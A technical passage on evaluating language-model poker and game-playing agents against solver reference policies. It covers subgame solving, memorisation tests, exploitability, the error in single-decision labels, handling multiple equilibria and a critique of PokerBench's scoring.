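The second approach is to solve only the part of the game that play has reached. A chess program can do this because the position on the board contains everything the program needs. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a coin game to show why hidden information makes this approach harder.

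Player 1 sees how a coin landed and either sells it or plays. Selling is worth $0.50 on heads and −$0.50 on tails. If player 1 plays, player 2 guesses the side without seeing the coin. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time. Playing is then worth $0.50 to player 1 on heads and −$0.50 on tails, the same as selling, so player 1 averages 0. If the two sale prices were swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing stage would be unchanged. The right frequency can't be found by studying the guessing stage alone, because it depends on what player 1 gave up by not selling.

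Using a rough policy for the whole game, called a blueprint, to estimate what the opponent holds when a subgame begins can produce a solution that is easier to exploit than the blueprint itself. In Brown and Sandholm's example, the blueprint has player 1 play three quarters of the time when a coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. When player 1 plays, heads is therefore 60% likely, so player 2's best reply is to guess heads every time. But player 1 can then sell whenever the coin lands heads and play whenever it lands tails, for an average of $0.75. The blueprint's own guesses, though poor, would have allowed only $0.50.

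When solving a subgame for player 2, safer methods let player 1 decline to enter it and instead take what a best response to the blueprint would have earned there. Player 2's new policy then gives player 1 no more than the blueprint did, so it can't be more exploitable.

An evaluator who uses a poker endgame by itself can avoid the problem by making the starting probabilities of both players' hands part of the rules. Brown and Sandholm's no-limit endgames include these probabilities. The solution is then correct for the endgame as defined, but the evaluator has to give the agent the same probabilities. Otherwise, the agent must guess how the hand began and may reasonably reach a different answer.

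The third approach is to learn estimates of value. A program can stop calculating partway through a hand and use a neural network to estimate the value of the rest, as the no-limit hold'em program DeepStack did in 2017. The network's input must include the probabilities of both players' possible hands as well as the visible cards and bets, for the reason the coin game illustrates. In a related method, Deep CFR, a neural network replaces the table of regrets.

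Practical systems combine these approaches. Libratus, which beat top professionals at no-limit hold'em in 2017, used an abstraction for the early rounds and, from the third round on, solved the rest of the game during play. The commercial solver that Wang and colleagues used can solve any two-player situation after the first shared cards are dealt, with an error below 0.3% of the pot. All three approaches leave some error in the reference policy, and the error from learned values is especially hard to bound.

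### When the solver and the agent play different games

A reference policy is valid only for the rules the solver used. Suppose a prompt tells the agent that a bet in Kuhn poker is two chips, while the solver assumes one. With two-chip bets, the game has an equilibrium without bluffing, so an agent that never bluffs may have reasoned well. The evaluator would still record its missing bluffs as a departure from the reference.

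A game's name does not reliably indicate its rules. Sobotka and colleagues' generalised Kuhn poker adds players and cards to Kuhn poker, and also has up to three rounds of betting and seven bet sizes. Its solution has little in common with the twelve-cell table for the original.

Kingston and colleagues reduce the risk by running the solver and the agent on the same implementation of each game, from the free software library OpenSpiel. However, a language model plays from a written description, which can omit or misstate something even when the program is correct. If two information sets produce the same text, the agent cannot tell them apart, though the reference policy may treat them differently.

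A simple precaution is to play the reference policy against itself through the agent's interface. In Kuhn poker, it should lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand as player 1. A different average over many hands would suggest a mistake in the setup rather than in an agent's reasoning.

### Memorised solutions

Kuhn poker's solution has been in print for over seventy years. A language model that outputs "bluff with the jack a third of the time" may have derived this or reproduced it from its training data. Researchers can distinguish the two by disguising the game, changing it so that the solution changes, or using a new game.

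A game can be disguised by rewording its rules without changing its structure. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes tic-tac-toe through unfamiliar rules that lead to the same possible games. The models could often adapt, which suggests that they were not relying only on remembered positions. But a model may still recognize the game and use what it remembers, as acknowledged in the paper.

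Kingston and colleagues changed the labels in their games and, separately, rescaled the payoffs, neither of which affects the equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, rescaling had no effect on the play of two of their three models. That isn't good evidence of reasoning, since a model outputting a memorised answer would also be unaffected. One of the two, OLMo, played the same way whatever card it held.

Changing the payoffs so that the equilibrium changes is a stronger test, because a player who recites the familiar answer would be wrong. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the equilibrium is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, instead of the usual one-third each.

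Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar test on twelve open models using well-known economic experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or gets nothing. In the altered version, a player who refuses gets 40 points, and so should refuse any offer below 40. Only the one model trained specifically for reasoning put its threshold in the right place. Two others moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold. These last failures look more like confusion than memory, so a wrong answer in the altered game does not by itself show that a model memorised the original.

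The same test would be easy to run in Kuhn poker by setting the bet to half a chip and leaving the ante at one. When player 1 holds the queen and faces a bet, calling then wins or loses 1.5 chips. If *p* is the probability that player 2 holds the jack, calling is worth 3*p* − 1.5 and folding is still worth −1, so they are equal at *p* = 1/6 instead of 1/4. Player 2 should therefore bluff with the jack one time in five instead of one in three. An agent that still says "a third" is probably reciting, while one that says "a quarter" may have made an arithmetic mistake. Changing the deck also works. With *n* different cards the game has 4*n* information sets, so a solver can handle even a 13-card deck, which has only 52, almost instantly.

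Models are least able to rely on memory when the games are new. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 9 billion parameters on randomly generated payoff tables for games in which both players choose at the same time. The model did perfectly on textbook games, but on the random tables the best of its four attempts came close to an equilibrium in only 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Choosing the single action with the best worst-case payoff would have succeeded in 72%, 74% and 28% of these games, respectively.

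Memory may not explain all of the difference between textbook games and random ones. Textbook games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma often have an equilibrium in which each player picks one action, while most random payoff tables with five actions per player require exact mixing probabilities. The model could also learn the skill, since it succeeded in 61% of games with five actions after training on solved games with two or three.

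Li and Huang invented a betting game about rovers crossing unknown terrain so that their language model couldn't draw on poker books when it proposed features. The model's groups still gave better policies than a simple ranking of the rovers. Frontier models also played at the equilibrium value in the newly generated betting games of Shadarevian and colleagues, which they can't have done by remembering those games' solutions. Memorisation is a more serious concern with small models like the one Nie and colleagues tested. The models in Kingston and colleagues' study are only slightly larger, at 12 to 14 billion parameters, and they played the standard version of Kuhn poker.

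## Measuring how wrong the reference is

A solver stops before it reaches an exact equilibrium, and abstraction adds more error. An evaluator who marks an agent wrong by a small margin therefore needs to know how wrong the reference could be. The standard measure, exploitability, covers the whole game, but evaluators usually label single decisions, and a reference with very low exploitability can still be badly wrong at a particular decision.

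### Exploitability and its units

Let *v*ᵢ* be the value of the game to player *i*, and let *v*ᵢ(πᵢ, *b*) be what the policy πᵢ earns against a best response *b*. The policy's loss is

δᵢ = *v*ᵢ* − *v*ᵢ(πᵢ, *b*)

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls the sum of the two players' losses NashConv, and divides it by the number of players to get exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' values add up to zero, so NashConv equals the total that the two best responses earn. An evaluator can therefore compute it without knowing the value of the game.

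Suppose both players in Kuhn poker choose every action with probability 1/2. Player 1's best response to the random player 2 earns 1/2 chip per hand, and player 2's best response to the random player 1 earns 5/12 chip per hand. NashConv is therefore 11/12 and exploitability is 11/24.

"Exploitability" can also mean the loss of one player's policy, as it did earlier for the player 2 who never bluffs. That policy loses 1/9 of a chip per hand. If player 1 plays an equilibrium policy against it, the pair has a NashConv of 1/9 and an averaged exploitability of 1/18.

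This easily causes confusion, as published figures for a program that folds every hand of hold'em show. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, give its loss as 0.75 big blinds per hand, while Timbers and colleagues list 1.50. Both figures are right, because the program loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, which makes 0.75 on average and 1.50 in total.

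Poker papers write thousandths of a big blind per hand as mbb/g or mBB/h, and 10 mbb/g equals 1 bb/100 (one big blind per 100 hands). Work on endgames usually reports error as a share of the pot instead. With ten big blinds in the pot, an error of 0.3% of the pot is 30 thousandths of a big blind. If that 0.3% is an average over the two players, one of them could gain as much as 0.6% of the pot by changing policy.

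### Computing a best response exactly

To find a best response, a program holds one player's policy fixed and works backwards from the end of the game. For example, if player 1 has the queen and checks, and the random player 2 then bets, calling is worth 0 and folding is worth −1, as in the CFR example, so the program chooses to call.

It then moves back to the first decision. Now that player 1 will call every bet, checking is worth 0 rather than −0.25. Betting is still worth 0.5, so the best response bets with the queen. The same procedure gives −0.5 for the jack and 1.5 for the king, so the average value across the three cards is 0.5.

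The program has to choose one action for the whole information set, weighting the opponent's possible cards by their probabilities. If it chose separately against the jack and against the king, it would use information player 1 doesn't have and overstate the error.

For limit hold'em, Bowling and colleagues used a faster form of this calculation that Johanson and colleagues had developed. After 1,579 iterations of CFR+, which took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines, the policy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, just below the threshold of one thousandth they had set for calling the game essentially solved. They had also computed an average policy, but discarded it because it was more exploitable than the policy from the last iteration. The average is the safer default, but a default is unnecessary when exploitability can be measured exactly.

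The same calculation gives lower and upper bounds on the value of the game. The dealer's policy guarantees at least 87.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the other player's policy holds the dealer to at most 89.7. The gap between these bounds equals the sum of the two players' losses. It is about twice the published figure of 0.986, so that figure must be the average of the two losses.

Match results are a poor substitute for this measurement. Bowling and colleagues played several older programs against their solution. The 2008 version of Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's competition entry, lost 22.5 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the 2009 version lost 18.9. But the 2009 version's exploitability was 441 thousandths, up from 267, so an evaluator who chose a reference by its match record would have picked the worse one.

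### Lower bounds for larger games

An exact best response is infeasible to compute for full no-limit hold'em. Lisý and Bowling's substitute, local best response, plays against the program under test and looks only one action ahead. It has access to the program's policy, so after every action it can use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the program holds each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands. It then estimates the value of each of its own actions, assuming that the program may fold immediately but that nobody bets again after that.

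Suppose the pot is 10 chips and the method is choosing between checking and betting 10. The opponent would fold 40% of its hands to the bet, and the method would win 45% of the time against the rest. The bet is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 10) = 6.1 chips. If the method would win 55% of the time against all the opponent's hands, checking is worth 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 chips, so it bets.

The assumption about later betting is crude, but it can't make the program look worse than it is. Local best response plays by the rules and sees only its own cards, so on average it can't win more than a true best response would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on what the program would lose to a true best response.

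Lisý and Bowling tested two Hyperborean programs and the second- and third-placed programs from the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. With 97.5% confidence, each lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. In the competition itself, less than 0.024 big blinds per hand had separated the top three.

Most of this error seems to have come from grouping cards. Local best response won 4,789 thousandths against the 2014 Hyperborean using only the bet sizes built into the program, and it won no more when it could use other sizes. Another program didn't group cards but was limited to four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything. A true best response limited to the same actions won just 90 thousandths against it. Local best response won 2,403 when it could use 56 bet sizes, because the program responded poorly to bets of other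 sizes.

A low result from local best response is much less informative than a high one. Against the same ungrouped program, and limited to the four actions, it lost 536 thousandths per hand, while the true best response won 90. Allowing it to bet early can also lower its result. Against the 2014 Hyperborean, it won 574 when it could bet in every round and 4,675 when it had to check or call through the first two. Extra options can't hurt a true best response, so the difference comes from the method's limited lookahead.

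Timbers and colleagues instead train a best responder by reinforcement learning, combining a neural network with a search over the opponent's possible hidden cards. Against a random policy, their trained network recovered 94% of the exact NashConv in Liar's Dice and 86% in Leduc poker. In no-limit hold'em restricted to four actions, it recovered 99% against a random opponent, compared with 65% for local best response. Against an opponent that always calls, it recovered 69%, compared with 99% for local best response, whose assumption about later play is exactly right for that opponent. Both methods give lower bounds, so an evaluator can run both and keep the larger figure, but neither method can show that a reference is good.

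### The error that abstraction adds

When a solver works on a version of a game that groups hands together, its policy can have a tiny error in that version and still have a large error in the real game. To measure the error in the real game, a program has to apply the policy to the original hands and compute a best response that can tell those hands apart.

Li and Huang did this for their two no-limit endgames, running the solver for 2,000 iterations on each grouped game. The table compares groups based on a language model's scores with groups based on expected strength. It gives the exploitability of the resulting policies as a share of the pot, averaged over the two players.

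| Number of groups | First endgame, model's scores | First endgame, expected strength | Second endgame, model's scores | Second endgame, expected strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.37% | 3.35% | 13.59% | 10.88% |
| 50 | 1.42% | 1.92% | 4.83% | 5.92% |
| 100 | 0.36% | 0.98% | 1.02% | 2.56% |

The model's groups were worse than the simple ranking with 20 groups, but better with 50 and 100. With 50 groups, grouping hands at random gave errors of 13.1% and 36.7% of the pot. The best method at that size grouped hands by their expected strength and by how much that strength varied with the last card, with errors of 0.5% and 2.5%. Unlike the language model's method, it needs a program that can evaluate poker hands.

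The second endgame had about three times the error of the first for the same number of groups. An evaluator therefore can't apply an error figure from one situation to another, even within the same game and with the same solver settings. The figures also leave out any error from restricting the bet sizes, since the best response was limited to the same sizes as the solver.

### From the whole game to one decision

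Even an exact measure of the reference's error over the whole game gives fairly little information about the error in a single label. The two are linked by the reach probability of the label's information set.

Let *e* be the most one player can gain per hand by changing policy while the opponent keeps to the reference. Let *r* be the reach probability of an information set where that player acts. Let the local loss *ℓ* be how much more the player could earn from that information set on by playing a best response instead of the reference.

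One change open to the player is to follow the reference everywhere except from this information set onwards. That gains *ℓ* in a fraction *r* of hands and nothing in the others, so the average gain is *r* × *ℓ*. No change can gain more than *e*, so

*ℓ* ≤ *e* / *r*

If *e* is 0.3% of the pot and play reaches the information set one time in fifty, the local loss can be as large as 15% of the pot. An agent that departs from the label there may be playing better than the reference.

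The overall error gives an even weaker guarantee for labels on individual hands, because an information set includes the player's own cards. After the first three shared cards, a player can hold any of 1,176 two-card hands. If all were equally likely, each would have a reach probability of at most 1/1,176, and an *e* of 0.3% of the pot would permit a local loss of three and a half pots. Wang and colleagues label individual hands using a commercial solver with an error of up to 0.3% of the pot. This doesn't make their labels bad, since a good solver's errors are unlikely to be concentrated in one hand, but the overall error can't be used to show that any particular label is correct.

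Large local errors occur in practice. In *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games*, Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2017) solved Leduc poker and a larger version with five ranks, and recorded the biggest local loss at any information set. In the larger game, standard CFR+ converged well overall, but its biggest local loss was about a hundred times that of a method designed to avoid such errors. In *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017) found similar results with a different family of solvers.

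The opponent's incentives rule out many other local errors. Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker hardly ever opens with a bet, and player 2's reference policy folds the king when player 1 does. Player 2 would lose very little to this player 1, because the decision would rarely come up. But player 1 could respond by betting every jack and queen, gaining nearly a chip per hand, so the error would show up immediately in the solver's exploitability. The errors that survive tend to be in positions the opponent can reach only by making a serious mistake. Kroer and colleagues give a zero-sum example in which one player blunders and the other, still following an equilibrium policy, passes up a payoff of 5.

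### Decisions the equilibrium never reaches

When the reach probability *r* is zero, the bound *e*/*r* does not limit the local loss. In Kuhn poker, this happens at player 2's reply to an opening bet if the solver converges to *a* = 0.

Bayes' rule gives no belief there, but equilibrium still determines player 2's policy. Let *c* be the probability that player 2 calls an opening bet with the queen. If player 1 bets the jack, a king calls and wins two chips, while a queen calls with probability *c*, so the bet is worth (−1 − 3*c*)/2 on average. Checking the jack is worth −1, so the bet is unprofitable only if *c* is at least 1/3. Betting the king is worth (2 + *c*)/2 on average, compared with 7/6 for checking, so this bet is unprofitable only if *c* is at most 1/3. Player 2 must therefore call with the queen exactly a third of the time, or player 1 would start to bet. An evaluator has a correct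 calling frequency for this decision but no equilibrium posterior.

The usual fix is to assume that players occasionally make mistakes, or "tremble". Every action then has positive probability, so play can reach every information set and Bayes' rule applies everywhere. The result depends on when the trembles enter the calculation.

The easy way is to solve the game first and add trembles afterwards. Kingston and colleagues mix a small uniform tremble into their solved policy at decisions it never reaches, and acknowledge that this does not produce a proper trembling-hand equilibrium. In Kuhn poker with *a* = 0, uniform trembles would make player 1 equally likely to bet the jack and the king by accident. A player 2 with the queen should then believe that player 1 is 50% likely to have the jack, which makes calling worth one chip more than folding. But the solved policy folds two times in three.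 An evaluator who combined this belief with this policy would be judging agents against an inconsistent reference.

Farina and colleagues add the trembles before solving, by requiring every action to be played with at least a small probability ξ. Both players take this into account. In Kuhn poker, player 1 would then bet the king three times as often as the jack, because any other ratio would give player 2 a clear preference between calling and folding the queen, which player 1 could exploit. After a bet, player 2's belief that player 1 holds the jack is therefore 1/4, the same as in the equilibria where player 1 opens with a bet. As ξ shrinks towards zero, the solutions approach an extensive-form perfect equilibrium.

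Farina and colleagues tried values of ξ from 0.001 to 0.1 in Leduc poker and got the best results between 0.005 and 0.01. With smaller trembles, the solver improved slowly at rarely reached decisions, while with larger ones, the forced mistakes themselves worsened the strategy. For any fixed ξ, exploitability in the original game eventually stops falling, because an exact equilibrium may need to give some actions zero probability.

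Trembles also don't identify a uniquely correct belief. If player 1 accidentally bets the jack once in a thousand hands and the king once in a million, an opening bet almost certainly means the jack. If the rates are swapped, it almost certainly means the king. Milchtaich (2026) objects in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* that standard equilibrium concepts let the theorist choose among such beliefs more or less arbitrarily. He proposes a stricter test, which requires a policy to be optimal for every belief that some pattern of trembles could produce. Some games have no equilibrium that passes. The Kuhn equilibrium with *a* = 0 fails because calling with the queen a third of the time is optimal only if player 1 is exactly 25% likely to hold the jack.

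An evaluator can avoid unreached decisions in Kuhn poker by choosing a reference with *a* strictly between 0 and 1/3, which reaches all twelve information sets. This is seldom so easy in larger games, where it is often better to score only the action at an unreached decision and leave the stated belief unscored. Scoring the action also needs care, since a solver may return equal probabilities at a decision only because it never learned anything there. Kingston and colleagues withheld their results for unreached decisions in Goofspiel and Dark Hex because the reference policy there was uniform.

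### Deciding which labels to keep

An evaluator also has to decide how close two action values must be to count as a tie. Suppose a solver for Kuhn poker stops early and has player 2 bluff with the jack 34% of the time instead of 33.3%. This costs player 2 only 0.002 chips per hand against a best response. But when player 1 holds the queen and faces a bet, calling appears to be worth 0.015 chips more than folding, though the two are equal at equilibrium. If the tolerance for ties is smaller than 0.015 chips, the evaluator would record every fold in this situation as a mistake.

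The tolerance should therefore be larger than the error in the action values at that decision. In this example, a tolerance of 0.02 chips would restore the tie and still leave an opening bet by player 1 with the queen marked as a mistake, since that bet costs 1/6 of a chip. Kingston and colleagues treat actions as tied if their values differ by less than one millionth, but the stated limit on their solver's error is 0.013% of the largest payoff. In Kuhn poker that limit is 0.00026 chips, 260 times the tolerance, so some true ties could count as preferences wherever the action values depend on the solver's policy for later play.

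The evaluator can compute the local loss directly wherever an exact best response is feasible. Otherwise, the bound *e*/*r* gives a rough filter. If *e* is 0.3% of the pot and the evaluator can accept a local loss of 5%, only information sets with a reach probability of at least 6% qualify. To include information sets reached 2% of the time at the same accepted loss, the evaluator would need a solution with an *e* of 0.1%.

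Solving the game again is a more practical check for large games. Plain CFR always gives the same answer from the same starting policy, so the second run needs a different starting policy, a version of CFR that samples hands at random, or a different bet menu. The evaluator then compares the two sets of labels and drops those that change by more than the tolerance.

Two solutions can give different labels even when both are correct. Two runs on Kuhn poker might converge to *a* = 0 and *a* = 1/3, so player 1 calls with the queen a third of the time in one solution and two thirds of the time in the other. Calling has the same value in both solutions, and so does folding. The evaluator should therefore drop the calling frequency but can keep the action values, and can still penalise an agent that picks an action worth less than the best one.

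Agreement between two runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. If both used the same card groups or the same four bet sizes, they can contain the same error. The ungrouped program that Lisý and Bowling tested would have repeated its error however often they solved it again. At least one run should use a finer abstraction. Filtering also changes what the evaluation covers, because the remaining labels come mostly from common situations. An evaluator should report how many labels were dropped and where, since an agent may well reason worst in the unusual positions that the filter removes.

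## Scoring a decision when several actions are correct

Even after an evaluator drops the unreliable labels, many decisions have more than one correct action. In Kuhn poker, player 2 should call a bet with the queen one time in three. Folding the queen on a single hand is not a mistake, but an agent that always folds it can be exploited. An evaluator can score such decisions in at least five ways, and some of them rank the same agents in opposite orders.

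### Why mixed actions have equal value

Suppose a policy sometimes calls and sometimes folds at an information set, and calling is worth more. The player could earn more by moving probability from folding to calling, so the policy can't be part of an equilibrium. At any information set that play can reach, all the actions an equilibrium policy uses must therefore have the same value against the equilibrium opponent, and no unused action can have a higher one. Game theorists call this indifference:

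*Q*(*I*, *a*) = *V*(*I*) if the policy uses action *a* at information set *I*, and *Q*(*I*, *a*) ≤ *V*(*I*) if it doesn't

where *Q* is the value of the action and *V* the value of the policy. With a solver's approximate policy, the equality holds only up to the solver's error. An unused action can also tie with the best one. When *a* = 0 in Kuhn poker, player 1 never opens with a bet holding the king, though betting and checking it are both worth 7/6.

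Because of indifference, a player's equilibrium frequencies depend on the opponent's payoffs and not on the player's own. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which Row picks Top or Bottom and Column picks Left or Right. Row wants the choices to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column wants them to differ. Row's prize for Top and Left is *k* times a base amount, and nothing else depends on *k*. Raising *k* does not make Row play Top more often in equilibrium. Row's probability of Top stays at 1/2 because that keeps Column indifferent, while Column's probability of Left falls to 1/*k*, or one in eight when the prize is eight times the base.

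*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) divides mistakes into two types. A value mistake (the paper's "EV mistake") is an action that the equilibrium never uses and that loses expected payoff even against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is an action that the equilibrium does use, taken too often or too rarely. In rock-paper-scissors, value mistakes are impossible. A player who always chooses rock breaks even against an equilibrium opponent but loses every round to an opponent who has noticed the pattern.

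An evaluator can spot a value mistake in a single action but can find a frequency mistake only in the policy. For the same reason, matches against a fixed solver reveal only value mistakes, as Provost and colleagues point out about their own benchmark.

### Five scores for the same mistake

Suppose player 2 always folds the queen to a bet and otherwise follows the equilibrium. Against an equilibrium player 1 who sometimes opens with a bet, this doesn't lower player 2's expected value, because calling and folding are both worth −1. Both actions are also worth −1 when player 1 holds the queen and faces a bet.

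A player 1 who knows about the habit can do better by bluffing with every jack:

| Player 1's card | Value of checking | Value of betting | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | (1 − 2)/2 = −1/2 | Bet |
| Queen | −1/3 | (1 − 2)/2 = −1/2 | Check |
| King | 7/6 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 | Check |

The best response wins player 1 an average of (−1/2 − 1/3 + 7/6)/3 = 1/9 of a chip per hand. That is 1/6 of a chip more than the game's value to player 1, which is −1/18.

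The next table shows scores for this player 2 and three others. Each follows the equilibrium except where stated. The first four scores cover only this decision, while exploitability covers player 2's whole policy.

| Player 2, facing a bet | Matches the most frequent action | Uses an action in the equilibrium's set | Value loss | Total variation distance | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
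| Calls with the queen 1/3 of the time (equilibrium) | 67% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always folds the queen | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Always calls with the queen | 0% | 100% | 0 | 2/3 | 1/9 |
| Always calls with the jack | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 5/18 |

Checking whether a decision matches the most frequent action is the simplest way to score it, and the most misleading one here. The exploitable player who always folds scores 100%, while the equilibrium player scores only 67%. This method also rates a call with the queen, which loses nothing against the equilibrium, no better than a call with the jack, which loses a chip.

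Checking whether the equilibrium ever plays the action avoids that problem. This check catches the call with the jack and accepts everything else. But CFR's average policy includes its early, nearly random iterations, so a bad action may have a frequency of 0.1% rather than zero. The evaluator therefore needs a cut-off frequency. The check also wrongly penalises actions that tie with the best one but that the equilibrium never plays, such as betting the king when the reference has *a* = 0.

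Value loss handles both of these cases, and it distinguishes a blunder from a slip that loses a hundredth of a chip. If an agent mixes actions, the evaluator averages the loss over their probabilities. But value loss is zero for every frequency mistake, because the actions being mixed have equal value. Wang and colleagues report this average for their decision trees and describe it as a local measure, not an estimate of exploitability.

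The distance between action distributions detects frequency mistakes but doesn't measure how many chips they cost. The player who always calls with the queen is twice as far from the equilibrium as the one who always folds it, yet is less exploitable. When player 2 has the queen, folding instead of calling gains player 1 three chips if player 1 is bluffing with the jack, while calling instead of folding gains player 1 only one chip if player 1 is betting the king. Folding too often therefore costs three times as much as calling too often by the same margin.

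Published distances also use different scales. Wang and colleagues divide the summed differences by the number of actions, while total variation distance divides them by two. In one of their examples, the solver calls 63% of the time, raises 37% and never folds. GPT-5.5 gave 12% for calling and 88% for folding. The total variation distance is 0.88, while Wang and colleagues' measure gives about 0.59.

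A distance from equilibrium computed from overall frequencies also ignores the order of play. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had pairs of models play 50 rounds of matching pennies, where the equilibrium is to choose each side half the time. Their three larger models came very close to those frequencies, mostly by alternating. In some runs, one player won every round even though the pair's distance from equilibrium was exactly zero.

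Variety of actions is a poor substitute for any of these scores. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) measures "strategic mixing" by the entropy of an agent's actions, which is highest when all actions are equally common. It groups decisions by betting round and seat but not by the agent's cards. A Kuhn player who always calls with the king and always folds the other two cards never randomises, but would get a good mixing score because the grouped decisions contain both calls and folds.

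Exploitability is the only one of the five scores that measures the loss from frequency mistakes. It requires the agent's probabilities at every information set where it acts, which are easy to get in Kuhn poker but infeasible to get in full hold'em. It also gives one number for the whole policy, without showing where the mistakes are. An evaluator can look for them by putting the agent's behaviour at one decision into the reference policy, as in the table above, but the separate results don't necessarily sum to the exploitability of the whole policy. Always folding the queen gives an exploitability of 1/6 and never bluffing with the jack gives 1/9, for a sum of 5/18, but a player 2 who does both has an exploitability of only 2/9.

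Value loss seems the best default score for single decisions. A large distance from the solved strategy is a reason to check the agent's action frequencies more closely, but only measuring exploitability can show whether the difference matters.

### When there is more than one equilibrium

Player 1's equilibrium policies in Kuhn poker run from *a* = 0 to *a* = 1/3, so scoring an agent by its distance to one of them penalises it for playing another. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trains poker programs to exploit weak opponents, uses *a* = 1/3 as its reference. An agent that plays *a* = 0 differs from that reference by 1 when opening with the king, by 1/3 when opening with the jack, and by 1/3 when facing a bet with the queen. Its average distance over player 1's six information sets is 0.28, though its exploitability is zero. The player 2 who always folds the queen is exploitable, but its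 average distance is only 0.06, about a fifth as large.

The choice of reference may also be arbitrary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the average policy in both CFR and CFR+ moves along this family of equilibria as the program runs, so the frequencies an evaluator gets depend on when the program stopped.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos avoid the problem by measuring the distance to the nearest equilibrium, which is possible when someone can list every equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, the evaluator would look for the single value of *a* that best fits all the agent's decisions together. Fitting each decision separately would be too lenient. A player 1 who bets the jack a third of the time and never bets the king matches some equilibrium at each decision, but not the same one. Every opening bet is then a bluff, and a player 2 who always calls with the queen gains 1/9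 of a chip per hand.

A full list of equilibria is seldom available for larger games. Exploitability is then a safer measure than distance from a known equilibrium, because all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value.

Equally unexploitable policies can earn different amounts against a weak opponent. If player 2 always calls with the jack, the equilibrium policy with *a* = 0 still averages −1/18 of a chip per hand, because it never bets the king and so never profits from the bad calls. The policy with *a* = 1/3 averages +1/9. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) therefore compares its exploitative programs with the equilibrium policy that does best against the same opponent.

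### PokerBench

*POKERBENCH* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test based on solver labels, counts the solver's most frequent action as the correct answer. It contains 11,000 decisions from six-player no-limit hold'em, 1,000 from before the first shared cards are dealt and 10,000 from after. The labels for the first 1,000 come from solutions published by GTO Wizard, a poker training company, and the rest come from an open-source solver.

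To keep the set manageable, the researchers allowed at most two raises in the opening round and sampled equally from eleven types of shared cards. They kept only decisions where the solution takes one action more than half the time. They also balanced the labels so that folding, checking, calling, and betting or raising were each correct equally often. Otherwise, an agent that always folded would have scored close to 90%.

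Five worked examples preceded each question. Action accuracy measures whether an answer gives the right kind of action, and exact match also requires the right bet size.

| Model (2025 results) | Action accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3 70B | 49.8% | 39.2% |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.3% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 40.0% | 26.0% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3 8B, trained on similar spots | 80.6% | 78.3% |

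An agent that picked at random among the kinds of action on offer would be right half the time when the label is to check, since the alternative is to bet, and a third of the time when the label is to fold or call, since it could also raise. When the label is a bet or raise, it would be right between a third and half of the time. That comes to roughly 40% overall, so ChatGPT 3.5 and the untrained Llama-3 8B, both now outdated, did about as well as guessing.

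Sattiraju, in *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, reran the test on seven newer models without worked examples. Action accuracy ranged from 27% for Qwen2.5-7B to 60% for GPT-5 mini, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 59%. GPT-4's older score is higher, but the prompts differed, so the comparison is unreliable. Qwen2.5-7B called nearly everything, so it scored highest on the spots where calling was correct and lowest on all the others. The other models' rankings also varied by type of action. Sattiraju notes that PokerBench doesn't publish action values, so evaluators can't calculate how much value each error loses without solving the spots again.

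Zhuang and colleagues checked their score against match results by playing three saved versions of their trained Llama model against each other, with action accuracies of 61%, 70% and 81%. Across 50,000 hands per pairing, the more accurate version won every pairing, by between 25 and 51 bb/100. They consider a win rate of 4 bb/100 very good among human players.

They then had the best version play GPT-4, which won by 22 bb/100 despite its lower score. The match lasted only 1,000 hands, so the size of the margin means little. Judging by the hand records, GPT-4 may have won because it often bet into an opponent who had raised in the opening round. Equilibrium strategies seldom make this play, so the training data rarely included it. GPT-4 made it in 15 of 60 opportunities and won all 15 hands.

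The evidence that PokerBench scores predict winning comes from three stages of one model's training. In the only comparison between different models, the lower-scoring model won. The labels come from a six-player game, while all the matches had two players.

The 50% filter removes spots where three or more actions share the probability and none has a majority, which are some of the decisions where mixing matters most. It removes few spots that mix between two actions, because one of the two nearly always has a majority. A spot where the solution calls 51% of the time and folds 49% passes the filter, and an agent that folds there is marked wrong for a choice that loses no expected value. An agent that followed the solution exactly would disagree with this label 49% of the time, which contradicts Zhuang and colleagues' argument that any near-equilibrium strategy must agree with their labels.

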